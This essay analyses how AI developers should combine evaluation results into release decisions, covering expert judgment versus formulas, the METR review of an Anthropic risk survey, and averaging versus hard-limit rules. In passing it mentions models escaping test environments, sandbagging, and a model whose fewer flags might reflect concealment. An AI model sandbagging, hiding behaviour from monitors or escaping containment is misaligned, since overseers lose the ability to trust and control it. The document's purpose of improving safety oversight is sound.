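A developer with few cases can get more out of them by adding information from elsewhere. One way is to use a prior, a statement of which weights are plausible before seeing the data. Ridge regression's penalty is mathematically equivalent to a prior centred on zero. To measure how much priors help, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, fitted the discriminations separately in each, and checked whether the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half kept it in the other. Without priors, those questions kept 28% of their estimated discrimination on one benchmark of harmful requests and 38% on another, compared with 68% and 76% with priors. Their cohort of up to 192 models is large for the field, so weights fitted to a few dozen releases would need priors even more, and experts would have to supply them.

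Pooling data across developers adds cases. One company's models may differ from another's, so it makes sense to pool only partly, by pulling each company's estimate towards the common average:

pooled = average + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (own estimate − average)

Here s is the standard error of the company's own estimate, and τ is how much the true values vary between companies. Suppose a company estimates a weight of 3, the average is 1 and τ is 0.5. The pooled weight is 1.4 if s is 1, and 2.6 if the company has enough data to reduce s to 0.25. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which measures how AI prices change after allowing for quality, does something similar with models' capability estimates, pulling the least precise ones most strongly towards the average for models that came on sale in the same month.

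This works only if companies run some of the same tests. Anthropic's internal results and Epoch AI's public data share only a few evaluations and models, so Anthropic warns against comparing its index with the public one.

Near misses, such as a model escaping from a test environment without lasting damage, are more common than disasters. It is tempting to think that counting them would tighten the bound on catastrophic risk, but on its own it doesn't. Suppose that 20 of 50 releases had a near miss and none of those became a disaster. By the rule of three, the chance that a near miss becomes a disaster could be as high as 3/20, or 15%. Multiplying by the rate of near misses gives

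20/50 × 3/20 = 3/50

which is the same 6% as before. The number of near misses cancels out.

Near misses provide an outcome that varies between releases, which a regression needs. With 20 near misses and 30 uneventful releases, a regression can begin to show which tests predicted the near misses, though 50 cases are too few for learned weights to beat equal weights unless some tests matter much more than others. Developers would also have to record near misses in the same way, or the weights would partly reflect differences in record-keeping. Someone would still have to judge how often each kind of near miss could have ended in catastrophe.

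## Do experts or formulas predict better?

Both sides agree that experts are needed to judge how close a near miss came to disaster. They disagree about whether experts or a formula should then combine the results into one prediction. Formulas have usually done at least as well as people at this last step, but mostly when predicting outcomes that were common and easy to check, such as college grades or relapse.

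### The record

*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) describes an early comparison made by the psychologist Ted Sarbin in 1943. A regression on class rank and an entrance test predicted students' college grades better than clinical psychologists who had the same data and much more. In one of Sarbin's two groups, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the grades, compared with 0.35 for the psychologists' predictions. In the other group, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.69.

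In a 1954 book that made the comparison famous, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of how well experts and formulas predicted outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. Most of the studies were of clinical psychologists. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

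Clinicians were outraged, and one objection from Robert Holt, their most persistent spokesman, was fair. According to Hogarth, Holt pointed out that the researchers had tuned the formulas on one set of patients before testing them on another, while the clinicians had no such practice. But later studies still favored the formulas overall. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and people were clearly better in 6–16%. Most of the rest were close to ties. Experienced judges did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones.

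Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), called the formula "almost invariably equal to or superior to" human judgment. When the two predict equally well, a clinic with thousands of patients has good reason to use the formula because it is cheaper. This reason is weak for an AI developer, which makes only a few major release decisions a year and can easily pay experts to work on them.

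Hiring and admissions are a closer match in one respect, because an employer also has to combine tests, interviews and simulations into one verdict. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. Experts and formulas had information that was matched as closely as possible, and the formula never used anything the experts lacked. These are the average correlations with each outcome.

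| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Success in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Neither the experts nor the formulas predicted well. For job performance, the formulas accounted for about 19% of the variation and the experts for about 8% (the squared correlations). In the last row, where the two nearly tie, the experts' figure is based on only 161 students. That row includes the only one of the 25 samples in which the experts predicted better, a 1964 study of 38 students. Faculty ratings in that study had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome, compared with 0.54 for the formula's predictions, but the faculty also had a measure of achievement that the formula did not use.

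Many of the formulas were regressions, so part of their lead came from overfitting. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the lead disappeared for two of the outcomes but did not reverse for any. In eight of the comparisons, the formula weighted its inputs equally, so it had no weights to overfit. The formula was ahead in all eight, by 0.07 to 0.17, although some of those comparisons involved the same people.

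### Why experts lose accuracy

The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed in the 1950s, splits an expert's accuracy into parts:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

Accuracy, rₐ, is the correlation between the expert's predictions and the outcomes. Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the test results predicts the outcome. G is how closely the expert's usual weighting agrees with the best one, and Rₛ is how consistently the expert applies their usual weighting. C measures any valid knowledge the expert has that no weighted sum of the results would capture.

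Suppose the tests allow a correlation of 0.6 at best, and the expert scores 0.8 on both G and Rₛ and has no extra knowledge. The expert's accuracy is then

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.38

If the expert applied the same imperfect weights with perfect consistency, the expert's accuracy would rise to 0.48. The models of the judges in Dawes's table gained accuracy in this way. To match the best formula's 0.6, the inconsistent expert would need a C of 0.45, which is a lot of extra knowledge. Kuncel and colleagues, citing a 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth, report that estimates of C are typically zero or very small.

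Inconsistency can help when it reflects insight, for instance if an interviewer rightly gives work history more weight for one candidate than for another. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) tested whether experts' inconsistency reflected such insight, using records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates and training in managerial assessment had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and judgment, and then overall. Yu and Kuncel compared the overall ratings with two kinds of random weighting of the same seven scores. The first kind, following Dawes and Corrigan, applied each of 10,000 random sets of positive weights to every candidate. The second drew new weights for each candidate, to imitate a judge with no policy.

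Random weights that stayed the same for every candidate reliably predicted job performance better than the psychologists did. In two of the three datasets, the psychologists' accuracy fell within the range produced by drawing new random weights for each candidate. This suggests that the differences in how they weighed the seven qualities from one candidate to the next were mostly noise. It doesn't show that they lacked expertise, because the formulas used their ratings of those qualities.

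Direct tests also show that expert judgments are often hard to repeat. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) reports that when pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their two ratings was only 0.61. When software developers estimated the same task on two different days, their estimates differed by 71% on average. Across 33 studies of traditional medical-school interviews, the typical reliability was about 0.42, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable scores.

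Panels can remove some of this noise. If four experts share the weighting in the lens example and their lapses are independent, averaging their predictions raises consistency from 0.8 to about 0.94 and accuracy from 0.38 to about 0.45. The gain depends on the experts forming their views separately. If a committee discusses a model before anyone commits to a number, its members may all repeat one person's lapse. Averaging also doesn't correct a wrong weighting that all the experts share.

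No developer has published a test of its own reviewers' consistency. A developer could run one with little effort by giving the same anonymised results to two groups of reviewers, or to the same group some months apart.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for letting people overrule a formula. In his example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, based on his habits. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because a fact like this outweighs all the variables in it. No statistician would have included broken legs among those variables, because they are too rare to show up in the data.

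AI evaluations have equivalents, such as leaked answers, sandbagging or the escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The lens research is only partly relevant, because it estimated how much extra knowledge experts used on average across many ordinary cases. A fact that matters greatly in one case out of a thousand would barely change that average.

The difficulty is that experts see broken legs where there are none. Take 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, 20 of which involve a real broken leg that makes the formula wrong. On the other 980 the formula is right 90% of the time, so it gets 882 right in total. Now let an expert override it. The expert spots 16 of the 20 broken legs but also imagines one in 10% of the ordinary cases. Those 98 needless overrides spoil 88 correct predictions and happen to fix 10 wrong ones:

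882 + 16 + 10 − 88 = 820

The expert has found most of the broken legs and still made the predictions worse. If the expert overrode only 1% of the ordinary cases, the total would be about 890, slightly better than the formula alone. So overrides are useful when experts save them for a few exceptional cases. This total counts both kinds of error equally. If every override is towards caution and a missed danger is far worse than a delay, a much higher rate of false alarms may be acceptable.

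Field studies of overrides roughly fit this picture. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers but let managers override its recommendations. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overrode the test more often made worse hires on average. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustment* (Fildes and colleagues, 2009) found more encouraging results in over 60,000 sales forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where staff could adjust a statistical forecast. Adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy, and upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

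Those patterns make sense if forecasters make large adjustments in response to real news, such as a planned promotion, and small ones because they want to tinker. The poorer results of upward adjustments suggest that forecasters were too optimistic about sales. An AI company's staff may similarly want their model to be ready, so an override that favors release deserves more suspicion than one that delays it.

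Experts also have to notice an unusual fact, such as a broken leg, before they can correct a formula for it. Harford repeats Dawes's story of a psychiatric patient who believed that he was growing breasts. Psychiatrists spent six weeks considering the causes of his delusion before someone asked him to take off his shirt. He was growing breasts because of a genetic condition. Freedom to depart from a formula doesn't help experts much if they settle on an elaborate theory without checking the facts.

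### When to trust intuition

Some experts predict very well. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could recognise babies developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A formula based on adult medicine would have counted those few in the wrong direction.

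Kahneman was known for studying flawed intuitions and Klein for studying skilled ones, such as those of fire commanders who choose a good course of action without comparing alternatives. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition is trustworthy under two conditions. The situation must be regular enough for its signs to predict what happens, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A situation can meet the first condition even when chance plays a large part, as in poker, where good play reliably improves the odds.

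An expert's confidence does not make up for the lack of either condition. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he could tell how well each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt just as sure about each new candidate, and he named this the "illusion of validity". Staff who have worked with a new AI model every day for weeks may feel similarly sure that they know it.

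Experts get good feedback on some of the judgments in a release decision but not on others. A security researcher who tries to turn a software flaw into an attack finds out within minutes or hours whether it works. After years of this, the researcher's opinion of a model's hacking skill deserves a lot of weight. The same is true of specialists who look for ways around a model's refusals. But experts get almost no useful feedback on the final question, whether releasing the model would lead to a catastrophe. A year without one may mean that the model was safe, that the safeguards worked, or that nobody dangerous tried to use it. By the time anyone could tell which, the developer has replaced the model with one that behaves differently.

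Experienced committee members can therefore be experts in parts of a release decision and still have no skill at making the overall decision. Their expertise may help, but nobody has shown how much.

The same lack of outcome data counts against learned weights, and it also prevents anyone from confirming that equal weights predict danger. Even if nobody ever measures the outcomes, a formula still avoids the noise that an inconsistent reviewer adds.

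How much that advantage matters depends on how well the tests predict harm. With Rₑ at 0.6, the expert in the example needed a C of 0.45 to match the formula. Suppose instead that the tests are only weakly related to real-world catastrophe and Rₑ is 0.1. By the lens equation, the formula's accuracy is then 0.1 and the expert's is 0.064 without extra knowledge, so a C of only 0.06 closes the gap. When the tests are poor, a little knowledge from outside them is enough to put the expert ahead, though both would predict very badly. The better someone thinks current evaluations measure danger, the more they should lean towards formulas, because they have more to lose by trusting experts.

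Kuncel and colleagues dispute the argument that experts adapt better to change. They write that nobody in their field has documented a case where changing circumstances made a formula inferior to expert judgment. The qualities that make a good manager have stayed much the same for decades, and Dawes showed that outdated weights do little harm unless one has the wrong sign. If circumstances did change, an expert could revise the weights and let the formula apply them.

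The last suggestion also applies to AI, but the rest is less reassuring there because a score that indicates safety in one model may indicate danger in another. For instance, Astra's lower number of flags could have meant better behaviour or better concealment. Personnel psychologists have never seen a job test reverse in this way, but an AI developer has to check for a reversal with every new model.

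### What experts have predicted about AI

The best evidence on release decisions would be a record comparing what experts expected from AI models with what happened. Little of this evidence exists, and in it experts sometimes expected too much and sometimes too little.

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. It asked them about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do so before 2030, but a comparison the institute ran with SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by the spring of 2025.

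By the experts' own estimates, then, the risk was five times what they had thought. They had misjudged an evaluation result, which was easy to check. The 1.5% risk estimate is nearly impossible to check, because even if it is right, such an epidemic would occur on average only once in about 67 years.

Software developers made the opposite mistake in a randomised trial that METR published the same month. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. They predicted that the tools would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed the saving had been 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with the tools. Economists and machine-learning researchers had forecast savings of nearly 40%. The slowdown itself means little now, because the tools of early 2025 are long out of date. The programmers' misjudgment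 of their own speed is more durable evidence, because it concerns people.

Biology experts underestimated AI and programmers overestimated it, so a developer can't correct all expert opinion in the same direction. The developer would need a record of past predictions to know how far off each group tends to be on each kind of question.

Experts don't always agree with each other either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) notes that specialists disagree about how much making biological weapons depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that turns written instructions into working laboratory procedure. When Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff how much Claude Opus 4.6 raised their productivity, their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Differences between their jobs must explain part of that range, but they all used the same tool and worked for the same employer.

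### METR's review of a staff survey

Those 16 people also provided the main evidence for Anthropic's conclusion in the February report that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development was "very low". Automated tests could no longer support this conclusion by themselves, because the model had reached or approached the maximum score on most tasks in one set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, just over the designer's 0.6 threshold for ruling out a model equal to an entry-level researcher.

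Anthropic relied instead on the staff survey, in which it asked whether there was a better than 50% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher outright within three months, given improvements to the surrounding tools. Anthropic reported that no participant thought so. Staff said the model couldn't manage week-long, ambiguous tasks or revise its plans well when given new information.

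METR reviewed this part of the report with access to unpublished material, including the survey questions, and judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the evidence does not adequately support the conclusion. One objection is that the lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 45%.

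The survey's answer options are far too coarse for a risk the company calls very low. Suppose the break-even probability of catastrophe is 0.1% and the true chance that the model can replace a researcher is 49%. Release would be acceptable only if that ability led to catastrophe in fewer than about 1 in 490 cases. The survey can't distinguish this situation from a much safer one. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

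The survey's wording could also have nudged people towards low answers. Its opening described it as a main input on whether to rule the threshold in or out, and the table with the crucial question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Five of the 16 people had at first given a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. METR found no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, though it saw only summaries. Still, people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in person than on a form. An even-handed procedure would also have questioned some of those who answered "unlikely".

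METR doubted that staff could estimate such things accurately, citing its experience with the programmers' trial. It was most sceptical of their estimates of what a model they had barely used might achieve with better tools. The sample was also small, with only sixteen responses.

Two further objections concerned the argument rather than the survey. First, Anthropic had treated AI research as the field where dangerous automation would appear first, and METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit case for it. Second, Anthropic had argued only that the model could not fully automate research, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments while people set the overall direction.

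The original version of the review, which METR (2026) summarised on May 8, raised another significant objection, that Anthropic had counted one of the five people it contacted as a no although that person never directly answered the question. METR's updated review drops this point because METR expected Anthropic to correct the count. METR also expected Anthropic to add that the improvements in the question were "modest". These expected corrections, which are Anthropic's reply as METR describes it, do not resolve the main objections about the survey. Anthropic could have vetoed publication under the review process but did not, and it removed nothing from the text.

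METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for reasons outside the report. It had run its own tests of the model, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the February evidence alone.

This episode partly supports both sides of the dispute. A rule that treated 0.6 as final would have led to the conclusion that the model might equal an entry-level researcher, but everyone who looked closely thought it did not. Anthropic's experts were right to distrust the number. However, they replaced it with a method that could not have detected the danger they were trying to rule out, and their conclusion turned out well partly for reasons they had not given. Evidence from months of public use also can't help someone who has to decide before the release.

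Anthropic had also overridden a threshold to be more cautious. In a trial of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high with the model as with only the internet, which was below the threshold of 2.8 times for stricter safeguards. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. Two cases are too few to tell whether its overrides are good on average, but a list of every override, with the reasons recorded at the time and the evidence that came later, would help.

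### An experiment

A better test would compare the methods on the same models, using outcomes that arrive within weeks. These could include the results of human uplift trials that nobody involved has yet seen, and whether outside attackers get past a model's safeguards in the first month after release. For each case, researchers would prepare one file of evaluation results. Each expert would write down a probability for the outcome before and after discussing it with the others. An equal-weight formula and a regression fitted to earlier cases would predict the outcome from the scores in the same file. A final group of experts would see the formula's prediction and could override it if they gave a reason.

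Some files should appear twice under different names, to measure how consistently the experts judge the same file. Others should contain a planted broken leg, such as a note deep in a transcript showing that the model had seen the answers. The researchers could then count how many planted broken legs the experts caught and how often they overrode the formula for no good reason. These two numbers determined the outcome in the cinema example.

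The number of cases needed to tell whether experts or a formula predict better depends on how much their accuracy differs. If only the formula is right in 20% of cases and only the experts are right in 5%, about 85 cases would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If those figures are 15% and 10%, it would take about 780 cases.

There are few frontier models, but each can supply many cases. Twenty models with 40 tasks each would give 800 cases. Cases from the same model are related, and if the correlation between them is 0.05, the 800 carry about as much information as 270 independent cases. A joint experiment by several developers could therefore detect a large difference between experts and formulas but would probably miss a small one.

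Even a clear result would concern uplift trials and jailbreaks, and would not be direct evidence about catastrophes. The researchers could narrow that gap by analysing models that resemble earlier ones separately from models that are the first to do something new. If the case for experts is right, they should do relatively better on the second group. If the formula beats them there too, the broken-leg argument would no longer be a good reason to give experts the final word on a frontier model.

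## Can a reassuring result offset a worrying one?

Most of the formulas that outperformed experts were weighted sums, and any weighted sum lets a good result make up for a bad one. That often suits hiring, where a strong work sample can reasonably make up for a nervous interview. It may not suit a release decision, in which case whether to use a weighted sum at all matters more than who sets the weights.

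### How an average can pass a dangerous model

Suppose a developer estimates, for each of ten separate harms, the probability that a model could enable it. Nine of the estimates are 0.10 and the tenth is 0.95. The average is

(9 × 0.10 + 0.95) / 10 = 0.185

With a cut-off of 0.30, the model passes, although it can almost certainly enable one of the harms. Even if the tenth estimate rose to 1.00, the average would reach only 0.19.

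A lower cut-off doesn't solve the problem. To stop a model that scores 0.95 on one harm and zero on the other nine, the cut-off has to be 0.095 or less, which also stops a model that scores a modest 0.10 on all ten. Unequal weights don't help, because if a score of 0.95 on any single harm is enough to stop a release, the second model will be stopped too. Experts who balance the evidence in their heads can make the same mistake as the formula if they let nine good results reassure them about the tenth.

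In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sort 19 safety benchmarks into the four kinds of harm that the EU's Code of Practice prioritises. Their public dashboard gives developers a score from 0 to 100 for each harm, where higher is safer. The overall scores match the plain average of the four, so a high score on one harm can offset a low score on another. xAI and Z.ai are almost level overall, at 59.6 and 59.3, but xAI scores ten points higher than Z.ai on cyberattacks and seven points lower on manipulation. The dashboard displays all four scores, but a rule that used only the overall score would treat the two companies alike.

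Users can also switch from average to worst-case results. The researchers gave each model several versions of every test item, including four rewordings and one version that takes place in a simulated workplace. The worst-case view keeps the model's lowest score on each item and then averages across items. It lowers the 18 models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

Some of that drop would occur by chance. If a model's score on an item varied randomly between versions, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the lowest of five scores would be about 23 points below the average. The rewording may also have changed the harm in some items, since human reviewers found that 83% of a sample of the new versions preserved it. For misuse, though, the worst case is still more relevant than the average, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until one version works.

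### Chains of necessary steps

An average can also raise the alarm over a model that poses little danger. Suppose an attack takes four steps, and the model's success rates on them are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.70, far above the cut-off of 0.30. But the attack fails unless every step succeeds, and if the steps are independent, the chance of that is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.07

If the steps are related, the chance may be higher or lower than the product, but it can't exceed 0.1, the success rate on the hardest step. A cautious developer who doesn't know how the steps are related can use the minimum instead. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) connects such non-compensatory rules with engineering, where the weakest component can limit a whole system.

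The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on a chain of this kind, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, half the total, but never finished the attack.

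Multiplying the wrong numbers would be just as misleading. The product needs conditional probabilities, meaning how often the model completes a step after completing all the earlier ones. Using 22/32 as Mythos Preview's success rate on each step would put its chance of finishing at about six in a million, when it actually finished 30% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished six times out of ten. If the rate is the same at every step, a 30% chance of finishing requires 96.3% per step, and a 60% chance requires only 98.4%. Small improvements on each step can thus double the number of completed attacks while barely changing the average of the step scores.

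A developer who relies on one weak step also has to show that it will stay weak. The Frontier Model Forum describes "bottleneck assessments", which check whether a model lacks a skill that an attack requires. If the model lacks that skill, the developer can conclude that the risk is low without measuring the other skills. But experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, or someone may later build a tool that supplies the missing skill. An attacker could also use a second model that is good at the step where the first one fails.

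Some attackers don't need help with the hard step. CSIS compares a threat to a gate that people reach by ladder, each arriving with part of the ladder already built. In the four-step example, an attacker who can do the last step unaided has a 73% chance of success instead of 7%. Retrying also helps. If a step has a 10% success rate, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 65% of the time, which raises the chance of completing the whole chain to 47%. Retrying is often cheap in a computer attack but slow and expensive in a laboratory, so a low success rate on one step is more reassuring in biology than in cybersecurity.

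### Fitting the arithmetic to the threat

The same four numbers can therefore justify very different conclusions.

| What 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 represent | How to combine them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates on four necessary steps | Multiply | 0.07 |
| Four noisy measurements of one ability | Average | 0.70 |
| Chances of enabling four separate harms | Chance of at least one | 0.999 |

The first and last results assume independence. In a chain, one reassuring result can outweigh three worrying ones, but across separate harms, a single worrying result should be enough to stop the release or escalate the decision, however good the others are.

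Real threats mix these structures, as Irregular's paths to harm do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, build a similar model of cyberattacks. A criminal can enter a network either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, so the chance of getting in is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each method works. With chances of 0.3 and 0.4, the criminal gets in 58% of the time. The later stages must all succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Finally, the model adds the expected losses from different types of attack. A sum is right at that last stage because a dollar lost to one attack adds to a dollar lost to another.

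Adding scores is also the right method when the tests are noisy measurements of a single ability, and this is the strongest argument for it. Suppose a suite has ten tests with independent, normally distributed errors. A developer sets a cut-off for the total score, and sets limits for an any-trigger rule, which stops a model if any one score crosses its limit, so that each rule wrongly stops 5% of safe models. The two rules then catch very different kinds of dangerous model.

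| How a dangerous model differs from safe ones | Caught by the sum | Caught by the any-trigger rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 standard deviations worse on all ten tests | 81% | 33% |
| 4 standard deviations worse on one test, the same on the rest | 35% | 93% |

A general increase in ability produces results like the first row, where no single result is alarming but together they are strong evidence. A model with one specialised dangerous skill produces results like the second row, where noise from nine irrelevant tests makes that skill hard to detect in the sum. The row a developer should plan for depends on whether the tests all measure the same thing.

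Hard limits discard information about how far a score is from the limit. If five tests of the same ability each have a limit of 0.80, a model that scores 0.79 on all five passes, while one that scores 0.81 on one test and 0.30 on the other four fails. Their averages are 0.79 and 0.40, so the rule passes the stronger model and stops the weaker one. It also treats 0.81 and 1.00 as the same result.

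Jin and colleagues found evidence that hazardous knowledge, resistance to manipulation and harmfulness of answers are distinct. Across 12 commercial models, the correlations between them ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, and models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted manipulation. This supports averaging several knowledge tests but keeping that average separate from the measures of resistance and harmfulness.

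### The price of many triggers

Each new trigger gives a safe model another chance to fail. If a test wrongly flags 5% of safe models, the chance of at least one false alarm from ten independent tests is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With 20 tests, the chance that a safe model triggers at least one alarm is 64%. A developer with a long list of tests, any one of which can raise an alarm, would spend much of its time investigating safe models, and its staff might learn to explain alarms away.

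Tests in a real suite usually overlap, which makes the combined false-alarm rate lower than it would be if they were independent. If all ten always gave the same result, the rate would stay at 5%. If their scores follow bell curves with pairwise correlations of 0.5, it is about 25%. However, tests that raise false alarms together also tend to miss the same dangers.

A stricter limit for raising the alarm also helps. If each of the ten independent tests may flag only 0.5% of safe models, the overall false-alarm rate falls to about 5%. But the tests then miss more dangerous models. If a dangerous model scores, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above safe models on the relevant test, the original limit would catch it 80% of the time and the stricter one only 47%.

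Retesting, when possible, gives a better tradeoff between false alarms and missed dangers. If a failure counts only when the model also fails a fresh version of the test, and the two versions err independently, a safe model fails both versions of a given test 0.25% of the time. Across ten tests, the false-alarm rate is 2.5%. The dangerous model still fails both versions 64% of the time. Repeating an identical test would help much less, because any flaw in the test would affect both runs.

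The number of alarms a rule requires matters as much as where the limits are. Suppose three independent tests each detect a dangerous model 70% of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 5% of the time.

| Alarms needed to stop a release | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3% | 14% |
| Two | 22% | 0.7% |
| All three | 66% | 0.01% |

If 1% of models are dangerous, the break-even reasoning favours blocking a release after one alarm when releasing a dangerous model is at least about 70 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If it is ten times as bad, requiring two alarms is better. Requiring all three makes sense only if the developer considers releasing a dangerous model barely worse than delaying a safe one.

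A good limit for one test therefore depends on the rest of the rule. Ben-Yashar, Nitzan and Vos (2006) derive this for hiring in *Comparison of Optimal Cutoff Points for Single and Multiple Tests*, choosing the tests' cut-offs together with the rule that combines them. An indicative threshold that works well for one biology exam used alone may be far too sensitive when 19 other exams can also stop the release.

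### Hurdles in hiring

Personnel psychologists have long compared compensatory selection, in which a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another, with multiple hurdles, which reject anyone who falls short at any stage. eCampusOntario's *A Practical Approach to Setting Cut-off Scores* gives the example of a fire service that might require at least 3 out of 5 on every criterion. This makes sense for a job in which an excellent interview can't make up for being unable to carry a hose upstairs.

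On average, though, adding up the scores works better than setting hurdles. Ock and Oswald (2018) simulated both designs and found that the compensatory one, which adds up the scores, selected people with higher expected performance and was worth more to the employer overall in most conditions. One reason is that a hurdle depends on a single imperfect score, whereas errors partly cancel in a total. The main advantage of hurdles is that they cost less. Iowa State University's *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* explains that an employer can save the expensive stages for applicants who pass the cheap ones. AI developers likewise run automated exams before they pay for laboratory studies.

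An employer who hires 100 people can tolerate a few poor hires, so a rule that improves average performance is a good one. A developer deciding whether to release an AI system is trying to avoid one rare and very bad outcome. Average performance is the wrong goal for that decision, so the hiring result doesn't settle which rule the developer should use. Hospitals face a problem more like the developer's, and they have data on how the two kinds of rule perform.

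### A hospital score with a hard limit

British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to spot patients who are getting worse. Nurses score each of six vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, from 0 to 3 depending on how abnormal it is, and add points if the patient needs extra oxygen. Under the original 2012 rules, nurses had to call a doctor if the total was 5 or more, or if any one sign scored 3.

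The second trigger was a consensus decision. The Royal College of Physicians (2017) reports that the group designing the score worried about ignoring an extreme reading because the total was low, although it expected this to be very unusual. A developer with nine scores of 0.10 and one of 0.95 has the same concern.

Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, tested the single-sign trigger on records of 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth. Calling a doctor for a score of 3 on any one sign, as well as for a total of 5 or more, would have raised calls by 40%, from 220 to 307 a day. Calls would have preceded only 3% more deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned intensive-care admissions, 3.08 a day instead of 2.99. Patients whose total of 3 came from a single sign had about a quarter of the risk of patients with a total of 5, yet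 the rules treated both alike.

By these figures, the total alone required about 74 calls for each serious outcome it detected, and adding the single-sign trigger required nearly 1,000 more calls for each additional outcome detected. The trigger would therefore be worthwhile only if missing an outcome were about 1,000 times as bad as making an unnecessary call. A hospital might well reject that trade-off, since a doctor who answers a false alarm is not treating someone else. For a developer who considers a wrong release 1,000 times as bad as a wrong delay, the trigger's benefits and harms would roughly balance.

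These numbers may make patients with a single alarming sign look safer than they were. Portsmouth's staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and one alarming sign may have worried them more than several mild ones, leading to earlier treatment. But *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in Birmingham with an updated version of the score. Based on each patient's first score of the day, adding the single-sign trigger raised alerts from 5.3 to 8.4 per 100 patients a day and raised the share of deaths and intensive-care admissions caught from 46% to 50%.

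A hospital can also be more cautious by lowering the cut-off for the total from 5 to 4. In Birmingham's data, this produced about 250 extra alerts for each additional outcome it caught, compared with about 400 for the single-sign trigger. The comparison is rough because the lower cut-off caught only 50 additional outcomes and the trigger only 20, but it suggests that a hospital wanting to miss fewer patients should consider lowering the cut-off before adding a trigger.

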